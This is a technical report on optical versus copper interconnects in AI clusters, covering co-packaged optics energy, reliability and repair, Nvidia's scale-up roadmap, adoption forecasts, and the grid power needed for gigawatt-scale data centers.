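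| Type | Energy, Bernadskiy and colleagues | Energy, Kohli and Teissier | Density | Repair | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable | 21 pJ/bit | 13.5 pJ/bit | about 1 Gb/s | swap the module | standard shape and interface |
| Linear pluggable | 13 pJ/bit | 10 pJ/bit | 1.3 Gb/s | swap the module | standard shape, matched to the host |
| Co-packaged | 12 pJ/bit | about 8 pJ/bit | 24 Gb/s | swap the laser; the rest stays in the package | designed for one chip |
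| 3D-stacked | 4.3 pJ/bit | no estimate | 160 Gb/s | swap the laser; the rest stays under the processor | designed for one chip |

The density differences determine what fits on a board. For a future GPU that sends 32 Tb/s, Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that linear pluggable modules would cover more than 20,000 square millimetres, about a third of a sheet of A4 paper. Co-packaged optics would enlarge the GPU's package by 23%, while the 3D version would enlarge it by 3.5%.

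Bernadskiy and colleagues all work for Lightmatter, which sells the 3D version of co-packaged optics, and one of their assumptions makes the ordinary version look less efficient. For the optics themselves, they use Broadcom's figures for a 51.2 Tb/s switch, 241 W for the optical engines and 118 W for the lasers, or 7 pJ/bit in total. Kohli and Teissier use almost the same value, 6.7 pJ/bit. The two estimates differ in the energy they add for the electrical circuits. Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5 pJ/bit, as much as for a linear pluggable module, because they assume that the signal still has to cross a wide strip of the package. Kohli and Teissier add a little over 1 pJ/bit, reasoning that a short path needs less correction. A purpose-built chip should come closer to Kohli and Teissier's figure, since shorter and simpler circuits are a main reason to co-package optics.

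Lightmatter's 4.3 pJ/bit is a design estimate for a future system, made up of 2.3 pJ/bit for the optics and laser and an assumed 2 pJ/bit for the circuits. Yi and Wilkerson do not study this product, but they argue that stacking optics and processors exposes the optics to the hottest part of the package, and that the energy used to keep the optics stable can cancel part of the savings.

### What link energy means for a site

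The table multiplies these energies by 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth per GPU.

| Link | Energy | Power per GPU | One million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-stacked optics (estimate) | 4.3 pJ/bit | 62 W | 62 MW |
| Passive copper | 5 pJ/bit | 72 W | 72 MW |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 pJ/bit | 173 W | 173 MW |
| Linear pluggable | 13 pJ/bit | 187 W | 187 MW |
| Pluggable | 21 pJ/bit | 302 W | 302 MW |

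These figures cover only the GPU's end of each link. The switches at the other end need the same bandwidth, which roughly doubles the total to about 600 MW with pluggable modules and 350 MW with co-packaged optics, compared with 144 MW for copper. A site with a million GPUs draws 2.5 GW at Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kW per GPU, so pluggable optics in the scale-up network would use the equivalent of almost a quarter of the site's power.

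The scale-out network carries far less data per GPU, so its optics matter less. Patel and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with three layers of switches needs 435 MW of IT power, including 17 MW for pluggable modules, or 85 W per GPU. Shainer, a senior vice president at Nvidia, estimates 40 MW for 100,000 AI servers, which is a similar 100 W per GPU if each server has four.

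### Co-packaged switches in use

Nvidia has introduced co-packaged optics in the scale-out network, while its scale-up links inside the rack still use copper. In August 2026 the company announced full production of its Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Nvidia claims a quarter of the lasers, a fifth of the power and ten times the mean time between incidents. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* describes an incident as anything in the optical path that takes a link down.

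"Full production" may still mean modest numbers. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cites TrendForce analysts, who say that shipments are going to selected partners and that the supply of working optical engines may be a limit.

A 1.6 Tb/s pluggable module has eight lasers, one per lane, according to Shainer. The co-packaged version needs only two because each is more powerful and feeds four lanes.

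NVIDIA's power claim covers only the optics. The company compares 25 W per 1.6 Tb/s port for pluggable modules with 5 W for co-packaged optics, a factor of 5. It had earlier given 30 W and 9 W, a factor of 3.3. Patel and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's InfiniBand version uses 4 to 5 W per 800 Gb/s, or 8 to 10 W per 1.6 Tb/s, which is closer to NVIDIA's older figure of 9 W. Meta measured 5.4 W per 800 Gb/s for co-packaged optics on a Broadcom switch, compared with 15 W for a pluggable module, a factor of 2.8.

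The saving is smaller for the switch as a whole, because the switching chip also needs power. In *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, the cloud company Lambda, an early customer, lists 3.95 kW for Nvidia's co-packaged InfiniBand switch and 7.0 kW for the standard one. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs has 216 such switches, so using the co-packaged version would save 658 kW. Lambda says this could power 470 more GPUs, but it counts only the 1.4 kW that each GPU chip uses. Each GPU needs about 2.2 kW when its share of the rack's other equipment is included, so the saving would power about 300.

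Either way it is about 3% of the cluster's power. Patel and colleagues arrive at a similar result from the other direction. Networking takes only 9% of the power in a cluster with three layers of switches, and co-packaged optics cut that by 23%, which saves 2% of the total. They can save 4% if the operator also removes a layer of switches. The number of GPUs that a network can connect is

N = 2 × (k / 2)<sup>L</sup>

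where k is the number of ports per switch and L the number of layers. Two layers of 128-port switches connect 8,192 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches connect 131,072. Nvidia sells a co-packaged switch with 512 ports, so even a very large cluster can manage with two layers.

Costs also fall only a little. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optics in Nvidia's first co-packaged InfiniBand switch cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, about half the price of the pluggable modules they replace. If Nvidia takes a 60% gross margin, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000, more than for the modules. They calculate that the whole cluster would still cost 3% to 7% less, mainly because the buyer needs no modules at the switches and may need fewer switches.

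In November 2026 Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged switches. The companies call this the first large deployment running production workloads (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Lambda found that the switches had the same throughput as conventional optics. The delay was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a large group of racks, where data passes through more switches. The co-packaged optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for conventional optics (Photonics Online, *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*).

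Lambda's published benchmarks include no failure rates. The "up to 15x higher reliability" in the announcement is Nvidia's figure, and Nvidia gives it as 10x in some of its material and 15x elsewhere. Cooler lasers tend to last longer, so the temperature reading gives the claim some support, but it isn't enough to establish whether the improvement is 15-fold or only 3-fold.

### How often links fail

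The best public failure data comes from Meta, which ran 15 of Broadcom's co-packaged switches for about 11 months. Patel and colleagues report a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours over 15 million port-hours (one port-hour is one 400 Gb/s port running for an hour). The figure for pluggable modules was 0.5 to 1 million hours, with an average of 550,000 across Meta's data centers. The co-packaged links therefore ran almost five times as long between failures as the average pluggable module.

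Large clusters need links that rarely fail, because the average time until some link fails is the mean time to failure of one link divided by the number of links. Lambda estimates that 128,000 GPUs need about 655,000 pluggable modules. If each module has a mean time to failure of 550,000 hours, one would fail every 50 minutes on average. With the same number of co-packaged links at 2.6 million hours each, one would fail every four hours. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* gives nearly the same mean time for co-packaged links, 2.5 million hours, but that figure is for the same Broadcom product.

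Meta's result is based on only about six failures, since the test covered 15 million hours and averaged one failure per 2.6 million hours. With so few failures, the true mean time between failures could be anywhere from roughly 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. Even the low end is better than Meta's average for pluggable modules, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The test also took place in a laboratory, where the temperature varies less than in a busy data center.

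Meta has since logged more than 50 million device-hours on newer systems, its engineer Drew Alduino reported in March 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). The early results again favoured co-packaged optics, but Alduino said that a firm failure rate would need more time. Converge Digest also quotes him as saying that "what really matters is whether the link stays up." Even when no part is broken, dust, faulty firmware or a control circuit that resets can briefly drop a link and stall a training run.

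### What happens after a failure

A technician can replace a pluggable module in seconds, and only that module's link is down in the meantime. With co-packaged optics, the repair depends on which part failed.

Lasers are the parts that fail most often, and designers have made them replaceable. Lambda's switches each have 18 removable laser modules, and each module feeds eight ports. With one laser per four lanes, a failed laser should disable one 800 Gb/s port, but replacing the module interrupts all eight.

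Everything else in the optical path is inside the sealed package. If an optical engine fails there, the operator may have to remove the whole switch, which had 64 ports of 800 Gb/s in Meta's test. Meta saw no such failure in 15 million hours. That rules out a high failure rate, but not a rate of one per 15 million hours, or about 0.06% per port per year. Patel and colleagues cite 0.06% as the rate of failures that nobody can repair on site.

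Even a rate that low could outweigh the advantage of co-packaged links in ordinary failures. In a year, with 100,000 ports, pluggable modules would fail about 1,600 times at Meta's average rate, taking down one port each time. Co-packaged links would have about 340 ordinary failures, but at the 0.06% limit they would also have up to 60 permanent ones. Each permanent failure would take down 64 ports, for a total of more than 3,700. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more hours of testing.

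Spare lanes could make permanent failures rarer. Kohli and Teissier calculate that an array of 512 slow VCSELs would have about 100 failures per billion hours, and that adding 10% spares would cut this to about 10. Their data on individual lasers comes from Coherent, the manufacturer. Operators can also design the network to route around a failed link. According to Converge Digest, Broadcom's Near Margalit told an industry meeting that a single AI cluster can have more than 260,000 optical endpoints and that "it's not realistic to assume zero failures".

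### Fibres, yield and dependence on one supplier

The core of a single-mode fibre is about 9 micrometres wide, so the manufacturer must align it with the channel on the chip to within a micrometre or so. A speck of dust can block the core. Technicians already spend much of their time cleaning fibre ends, and Patel and colleagues ask what dust will do inside a co-packaged switch, where technicians cannot easily reach it. Nvidia uses detachable connectors, which let machines attach the fibres at the last stage of assembly.

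Co-packaging also makes manufacturing riskier, because one bad part can ruin an expensive package. If each of n optical engines works after assembly with probability y, the whole package works with probability y<sup>n</sup>. Broadcom's newest co-packaged switch has 16 engines, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Unveils 102.4 Tbps "Davisson" CPO Switch for AI Clusters*. If 99% of engines worked, only 85% of these switches would, and if 99.9% worked, 98% would. Nvidia tests every engine before attaching it and advertises a "guaranteed 100% yield", but a test at that point cannot detect damage caused by attaching the engine.

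Co-packaged optics also give buyers less choice, because they come from whoever sells the chip. Several manufacturers make pluggable modules to the same standards, so a customer can choose between competing suppliers and upgrade the optics separately from the switch. Patel and colleagues do not expect large cloud companies to adopt co-packaged optics quickly for scale-out, given the small savings there, and consider scale-up the more important use.

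Some designs avoid part of the problem by placing the optical engine close to the chip but in its own socket. This near-packaged arrangement has a longer electrical path than full co-packaging, so it saves less energy. Yi and Wilkerson consider it a sensible compromise because it keeps the optics away from the worst of the heat and lets a technician replace a failed engine without discarding the processor.

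## How soon will optical links replace copper inside the cluster?

Most links between racks are already optical, because copper reaches no further than a neighbouring rack. In these optical links, co-packaged optics (CPO) have begun to replace pluggable modules, as in the Lambda cluster that Rojas described. The dispute is about the scale-up network, where Nvidia still uses copper. Nvidia plans to add optics first in scale-up groups that span several racks. It is less clear whether optics will also replace the copper inside the rack.

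### Nvidia's roadmap

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has often been asked whether scale-up links will be copper or optical. When the company presented its plans in March 2026, he told the audience, "We're going to do both", according to the transcript (NVIDIA, 2026).

Nvidia's plans involve two rack designs. It introduced the 72-GPU Oberon with Blackwell and still uses it for Vera Rubin. Kyber is denser, with 144 GPUs. Nvidia lists three sizes of scale-up group for Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, and a much larger one for Feynman, planned for 2028.

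| Generation | GPUs in the group | Racks | Inside the rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 72 | 1 Oberon | copper | – |
| Rubin Ultra | 72 | 1 Oberon | copper | – |
| Rubin Ultra | 144 | 1 Kyber | copper | – |
| Rubin Ultra | 576 | 8 Oberon | copper | optics |
| Feynman | 1,152 | 8 Kyber | disputed | optics |

Patel and colleagues expect Feynman to come in all-copper groups of 72 and 144 GPUs as well, so most customers could keep buying copper systems.

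The 576-GPU group needs a second layer of switches. In a 72-GPU rack, every GPU has a link to every switch, so a message crosses only one switch. This works as long as each switch has a port for each GPU. In the larger group, copper connects the GPUs to the switches in their own rack, and optics connect the switches of different racks. Nvidia has already built a working prototype, Polyphe, from Blackwell hardware.

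Nvidia wants co-packaged optics for the links between racks because they use less energy than pluggable modules. Bernadskiy and colleagues put pluggable modules at 21 pJ/bit and co-packaged optics at 12 pJ/bit. If every Rubin Ultra GPU could use its full 14.4 Tb/s between racks, each rack would send out 1,037 Tb/s. This would take about 22 kW at each end of the links with pluggable modules, and about 12 kW with co-packaged optics.

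In July 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the 576-GPU system to be delayed or to ship in low volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expected no production-ready scale-up switch with co-packaged optics before Feynman. Patel and colleagues had already described the 576-GPU system in March as a low-volume product for testing. If Kyber also slips to 2028, as SemiAnalysis reported, the largest Rubin Ultra group in 2027 will have 72 GPUs, no more than Nvidia's racks have had since 2024.

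According to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese financial news report by 龙, SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. With two dies per GPU, a Kyber rack would need roughly 312 to 454 kW by the method used above, instead of 600 kW.

Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Tom's Hardware could not establish whether that meant the original roadmap or a revised one. Tu (2026) reported in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that suppliers in Taiwan thought the Kyber delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. That is plausible because the same chips also fit into Oberon racks.

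### Two systems called NVL576

The name "NVL576" refers to different systems in older and newer articles. When NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that Kyber "connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs", it was counting dies. It now counts packages, so the eight-rack NVL576 has four times as many GPU packages as the single Kyber rack that first had the name. For the same reason, NVIDIA renamed its Vera Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72, and NVL144 now means a Kyber rack.

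### Will the 1,152-GPU system be "all CPO"?

Nvidia has given different accounts of the Feynman system. On its technical blog, it promises "direct optical interconnects for rack-to-rack scale-up", which would still allow copper inside each rack. But according to Patel and colleagues, Huang told financial analysts in March 2026 that the system would be "all CPO". Taken literally, this means the GPUs themselves would send out light and the copper midplane would disappear.

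Huang's keynote fits both accounts. He said Feynman would have Kyber with copper scale-up and Kyber with CPO scale-up, and a summary by NVIDIA (2026) repeats this. He may have meant two kinds of rack, one copper and one optical. He may also have meant a copper rack that customers can buy alone or connect to seven others with optics.

Patel and colleagues think the second reading is more likely. They report that Nvidia's current plan uses copper between the GPUs and the switches, and they argue that copper is easier to manufacture, cheaper and more reliable. They also warn that the system is still years away and could easily change.

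Bandwidth is the best argument for the all-optical reading. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that Nvidia's roadmap raises the bandwidth per rack from about 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s for Feynman. A Kyber rack with 144 GPUs at Rubin Ultra's speed would have 518 TB/s, so a Feynman rack with the same number of GPUs would need about twice as much per GPU. Nvidia has not managed to double the speed of its copper lanes again, so it would have to use optics or fit twice as many wires into a midplane that manufacturers already struggle to build. Patel and colleagues' forecast avoids this problem because they expect a smaller increase in bandwidth, which they call not "that amazing".

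### Huawei and Google already use optics for scale-up

Optical scale-up networks already exist outside Nvidia. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects all 384 of its accelerators with pluggable optical modules, and its total bandwidth is over a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second, according to Bernadskiy and colleagues. That is about 2.6 Tb/s per accelerator, little more than a third of what a Blackwell GPU has.

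This lower bandwidth keeps the power use of pluggable modules manageable. At 21 pJ/bit, the modules at each accelerator's end of the links would use about 55 W, compared with 302 W for a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of bandwidth. Huawei's group is more than five times as large as Nvidia's group of 72 GPUs, but each accelerator exchanges data more slowly.

Google instead connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row links back to the first. The grid consists of cubes of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4). Copper connects neighbours inside each cube. A cube has 16 outgoing links on each of its six faces, and these 96 links run over fibre to optical circuit switches. A full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips has 144 cubes.

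An ordinary switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out again as light. An optical circuit switch skips all of this and only redirects the beam:

1. A lens turns the light from each incoming fibre into a narrow parallel beam.
2. The beam hits a tiny mirror, which tilts to aim it at a second mirror.
3. The second mirror tilts to send the beam into the chosen outgoing fibre.

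The switch needs very little power, because it has no lasers for the data and does no signal processing. It adds almost no delay beyond the travel time of the light. It works at any data rate, so Google can keep it when faster optical modules arrive. The modules at both ends of each fibre must still convert the signal, so the switch does not remove their cost or energy use.

Its mirrors take milliseconds to move, thousands of times too long to redirect individual messages between chips. Google therefore sets the connections before a job starts and normally leaves them unchanged until it ends. If a chip fails, the operator can still replace the cube containing it with a spare without touching a cable. They can also divide a pod into several smaller ones, or change the proportions of the grid to suit a particular model.

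The torus also has drawbacks. In a grid of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, a message to the most distant chip takes 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 hops, while a message within an Nvidia rack crosses a single switch. Bernadskiy and colleagues write that a torus handles tensor and pipeline parallelism well, since most of that traffic goes between neighbours in a fixed pattern. Expert parallelism can congest it, because the model's router may send a token to any chip.

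### Copper where possible, or optics soon?

Copper is well suited to links inside the rack. It uses 5 pJ/bit, less than any co-packaged optics in production, and has no lasers that can fail. Fibre's main advantage is reach, which matters little inside a two-metre rack. Broadcom expects copper to remain dominant inside racks until at least 2028, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects* (2026). The forecast is more credible because Broadcom sells co-packaged switches and would benefit from a faster change, although it also sells the circuits that drive copper links.

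The case for optics is that copper has become hard to extend. *Inside optical and the battle for scale* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes copper as "running out of road". Analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware describe the Kyber midplane as three 26-layer boards pressed into one of 78 layers, almost a square metre in area, with traces no more than 25 micrometres apart. This board reportedly delayed Kyber by over a year, and it only doubles the group from 72 to 144 GPUs.

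Competition could also speed up the change. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis argues that the Kyber delay gives AMD's MI500X and an upcoming Google TPU a chance to overtake Rubin Ultra in the size of their scale-up groups. Nvidia is preparing for more optics in any case. TrendForce reports that the company has invested $4 billion in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and optical parts, and has signed multiyear purchase agreements with both.

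Patel and colleagues expect optics between racks, and most advocates of optics accept that copper is cheaper for links of about a metre. The two sides disagree mainly about the link from the GPU to its first switch, and about whether larger groups of GPUs are worth the extra cost.

Yi and Wilkerson make a different objection, that solving the wrong problems stalls deployment. Photonics researchers compete on energy per bit and bandwidth density. Yi and Wilkerson argue that operators care more about whether the optics stay stable when the processor heats up, whether manufacturers can build the package without discarding too many units, and whether a technician can repair it. A link that uses slightly more energy but rarely fails may let the cluster do more work per watt.

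They propose judging designs by "yield-adjusted bandwidth", which counts the packages lost in manufacturing. Suppose one design offers 30% more bandwidth than another, but only 70% of its packages work, compared with 95% for the other. For the same number of packages started, it delivers 1.3 × 0.70 = 0.91 units of bandwidth, and the simpler design delivers 0.95. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

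Yi and Wilkerson also want standard interfaces inside the package, so that buyers can combine optical engines and processors from different companies. Optics built for one processor become obsolete along with it, and new accelerators appear about once a year. They argue their case without new measurements. Meta's failure data are evidence against part of it, but the data come from switches in a laboratory. An optical engine next to a GPU would face more heat and larger temperature swings, and its failure could disable a much more expensive part.

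Some buyers seem to share these concerns. Near-packaged optics gained support in 2026 as problems with CPO became apparent. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) reports that analysts expect near-packaged optics to sell in volume until the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis calls the technology an interim step between pluggable modules and full CPO.

Nvidia's research is moving the optics even closer to the chip. In October 2026 the company showed a prototype called Optics-on-Interposer (Rojas, 2026, *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*). In today's co-packaged designs, the optical engine sits on the package's base, which is made of organic material. The prototype puts it on the interposer, a sheet of silicon that carries the compute chips. Silicon allows much finer wiring than the organic base, so more data can cross from chip to optics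 in the same space, and the signal loses less power on the way.

The prototype is meant for systems after 2028, so it does not affect Rubin Ultra. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* also calls it a prototype. In Yi and Wilkerson's terms, it is a compromise between optics stacked under the processor and optics in a socket.

### A modelled 2.7-fold cut in training time

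The most striking number in favour of optical scale-up comes from Lightmatter. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that their optical links would cut training time by a factor of 2.7 compared with copper. They did not run any training. They estimated the time for computing, memory access and communication with formulas, and they calculated each message as

t = α + βn

where α is the fixed delay, β the time per byte and n the number of bytes. The formula has no term for congestion.

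Two modeled systems, one with copper links and one with optical links, each use 32,768 GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The copper system has scale-up groups of 144 GPUs, with 14.4 Tb/s per GPU. The optical system has groups of 512, with 32 Tb/s per GPU. Both use the same processors and 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet between groups. The comparison therefore changes both group size and link speed at once.

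A second comparison separates them by giving both systems groups of 512. The table shows how much longer training takes with the slower links.

| Experts used per token | Total experts | Groups of 512 in both systems | Copper in groups of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 256 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |

With 256 experts, faster links alone account for a factor of 1.3, and the larger group accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. With 32 experts, the larger group adds only about 14%.

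The size of the group matters so much because of how the model is split across GPUs. The model uses tensor parallelism across units of 16 GPUs, and a complete set of experts occupies 32 units, or 512 GPUs. The optical group has exactly 512 GPUs, so all expert traffic stays on the fast links. A group of 144 GPUs holds only nine of the 32 units, so most tokens have to reach their experts over Ethernet, which has a ninth of the bandwidth of the copper scale-up links.

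In practice, developers would adapt the model to the network they have. Bernadskiy and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V2 limits each token to experts on a few devices, which reduces traffic between groups. They reasonably count the freedom to drop such limits as an advantage of optics, but a copper system that used them should be less than 2.7 times slower. The CCL-Bench simulation described earlier also showed little gain beyond groups of 32, although it covered a smaller cluster of 256 GPUs.

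The comparison favours copper by assuming that Kyber arrives on time. If it slips, copper groups will have 72 GPUs, half the number assumed, for another year or more. Even so, 2.7 is best read as the upper end, for a model that happens to fill the optical group exactly. The gain of 1.3 to 1.4 from faster links depends less on how closely the model fits the group.

Any optical link with the same bandwidth and reach as Lightmatter's would give the same speed in these formulas, but its power use would differ. At 32 Tb/s, Lightmatter's design would use 138 W per GPU if it achieves its estimated 4.3 pJ/bit, while ordinary co-packaged optics would use 384 W. Copper at 14.4 Tb/s uses 72 W.

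### Adoption forecasts and their record

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, estimated in March 2026 that CPO would make up about 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centers that year. It forecast that the share could reach 35% by 2030.

This would be a 70-fold increase in four years, with the share nearly tripling each year. At a steady growth rate, the share would be about 1.4% in 2027, 4% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. Two-thirds of the increase would come in the last year, so a one-year delay would leave the 2030 share at 12% instead of 35%.

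Other forecasts also predict fast growth, but at very different rates. DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal* (April 2026) projected growth of 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, which would multiply the market by 34. TrendForce's newest estimate, which combines CPO and near-packaged optics, puts the market at about $100 million in 2025 and more than $39 billion in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028*. The market would then multiply by about 390 in five years, or 3.3 each year, compared with 2.4 each year in DIGITIMES's forecast. DIGITIMES leaves out external lasers and TrendForce includes near-packaged optics, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

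TrendForce's 35% figure is CPO's share of optical modules and excludes copper cables, so reaching it would not mean that optics had replaced 35% of copper links. If Nvidia uses CPO to connect its racks into larger scale-up groups, the share will rise even if every rack keeps its copper and every pluggable module stays in use.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) has tended to develop in the direction people expected, but later than they expected. Yi and Wilkerson cite a 2021 demonstration of CPO for switches and a March 2023 industry specification for a co-packaged module, but volume production began only in 2026. Telecompaper reported in July that Broadcom was still making limited shipments of its 51.2 Tb/s co-packaged switch, and that production capacity for silicon photonics and advanced packaging could limit growth.

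Bernadskiy and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they predicted high-volume manufacturing of CPO in 2026. Nvidia announced full production of its CPO Ethernet switches that August, but CPO made up only about 0.5% of optical modules, so the forecast somewhat overstated the volume.

Predictions for scale-up have been less accurate. According to Patel and colleagues, many observers had hoped to see CPO inside the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, but Nvidia chose copper. In March 2026 TrendForce thought optical scale-up across racks could appear as early as Rubin Ultra, but four months later SemiAnalysis expected it only in small numbers at best. Copper schedules, including Kyber's, have also slipped, so a delay to one technology does not necessarily bring the other forward.

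On this evidence, optics between the racks of an Nvidia scale-up group will probably not reach large volumes before the Feynman generation arrives in 2028 or later. Copper will probably carry most of the traffic inside those racks until at least then. Yi and Wilkerson expect that CPO, if successful, will take over some links inside the rack within five to ten years, which would mean the early to mid-2030s.

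### What a larger scale-up group changes

Developers could use a larger group of GPUs to train models with more and smaller experts. Lightmatter calculates that going from 32 experts to 256 lengthens training by only 2% on the optical system. Engineers could also divide up a model more freely, because they would no longer have to fit the most demanding traffic into 72 or 144 GPUs. If optics also replaced the copper inside the rack, operators could space the GPUs further apart, which would make each rack easier to cool.

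The site would still need about as much power as before. The 32,768 GPUs in Lightmatter's example would need about 82 MW at Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kW per GPU, whether they work in groups of 144 or 512. The faster optical links would add about 2 MW with Lightmatter's design or 10 MW with ordinary co-packaged optics, and including the switches would roughly double either figure. The GPUs would also run closer to their maximum power because they would spend less time waiting for data.

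Faster links save energy on each training run. If a run went 2.7 times as fast at the same power, it would use 63% less electricity. But the site would need the same grid connection, and developers have so far tended to use such gains to train larger models. Training with more GPUs at once still requires more power.

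## How much electricity can one site get, and how quickly?

The largest AI campuses now need more than 1 GW, about as much as a large power plant produces. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that 2 GW sites were already partly running in May 2026. A developer can put up the buildings in one to four years, but a US grid connection of that size often takes longer. Developers therefore generate their own electricity, build next to power plants, or agree to use less when the grid is short of power.

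### From chips to the grid connection

A site with 1 GW of IT power has about 877 MW for accelerator racks, under Epoch AI's rule that other computing equipment adds 14% to the racks' power. The table shows how many racks that would supply.

| Rack | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 120 kW | 7,300 | 526,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lowest profile | 156 kW | 5,600 | 405,000 |
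| Vera Rubin NVL72, highest profile | 227 kW | 3,900 | 278,000 |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 1,460 | 211,000 |

A site with 1 GW of computing equipment also needs power for cooling and electrical losses. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the grid has to deliver 1.2 to 1.4 GW on the hottest day. At Epoch AI's typical factor of about 1.3, the utility must reserve 1.3 GW, even though the site will usually draw less. At 70% of that capacity, the site would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year.

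Epoch AI's records of construction times instead give the power of the whole facility, so a site listed at 1 GW has only about 770 MW for computing.

The site has to take this power at high voltage. If V is the voltage between two wires of a three-phase line and I the current in each wire, the line delivers

P = √3 × V × I

Delivering 1.3 GW at 345 kilovolts (kV) takes about 2,200 amperes per wire, ignoring reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. At 34.5 kV it would take 22,000 amperes, and the same wire would lose a hundred times as much energy as heat, because that loss grows with the square of the current. Large transformers at the site's substation reduce the voltage, and smaller ones near each building reduce it again. If each large transformer can carry 300 MW, the site needs five, plus a spare.

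Inside the buildings, the power usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to batteries if the grid voltage drops. Server power supplies then convert the power to direct current for the chips.

### Why a grid connection takes years

Before connecting a site of this size, a utility has to check whether its grid can carry the load. Engineers simulate the hours of highest demand, then repeat the simulation with a line, transformer or power plant out of service. If any equipment would overload, the utility has to reinforce it before connecting the site. Epoch AI reports in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that US requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Load Growth* that some utilities report delays of seven to ten years.

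Reinforcing the grid also takes equipment that is in short supply. Norris and colleagues cite a US advisory council's finding that transformers took two to five years to arrive in 2024, up from less than a year in 2020, and that their cost had risen by 80%. High-voltage circuit breakers took almost three years to arrive in late 2023. Manufacturers are adding capacity slowly. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030.

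Transmission lines set a limit on the size of a site as well as on its timing. The power that a long alternating-current line can carry is roughly

P = (V² / X) × sin δ

where V is the voltage, X the line's reactance (its opposition to changes in current) and δ the angle by which the voltage wave at the receiving end lags behind the sending end. Operators keep δ well below 90 degrees, because beyond that point the two ends can fall out of step. Reactance grows with length, so a line twice as long carries about half as much. Doubling the voltage quadruples the power.

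The highest transmission voltage in the US is 765 kV, and Epoch AI estimates that a corridor with two such circuits can carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A site that needs 1.3 GW would use about a fifth of that, and a 10 GW site would need more than the whole corridor. Few places have a 765 kV line with that much spare capacity, since these lines already serve other customers.

Utilities also hesitate to build so much for one customer. A new line or substation lasts for decades, but demand for AI could fall or a young company such as OpenAI could fail. Other customers might then have to pay for equipment that nobody uses. Epoch AI argues that utilities may therefore prefer several smaller sites in different regions, where they could more easily find new customers. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5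 GW would "take some work".

Contracts can shift part of this risk to the data center, but the parties disagree about the terms. In August 2026 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft was disputing its service agreements in Wisconsin, which it said failed to protect other customers. In Illinois, a developer accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data center.

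### Buildings go up faster than power lines

Among the large US sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The low end was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site, and several of the other dates were also forecasts. Epoch AI's more recent summary, *AI data centers*, says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but a site can begin operating long before it reaches 1 GW.

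Epoch AI measures a site's build time from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun, and usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. It estimates the site's power from documents and the cooling equipment visible on the roofs. Epoch AI says its cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, although its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 where it could compare them with other evidence. An error that large could make the estimated date on which a site reached 1 GW wrong by months.

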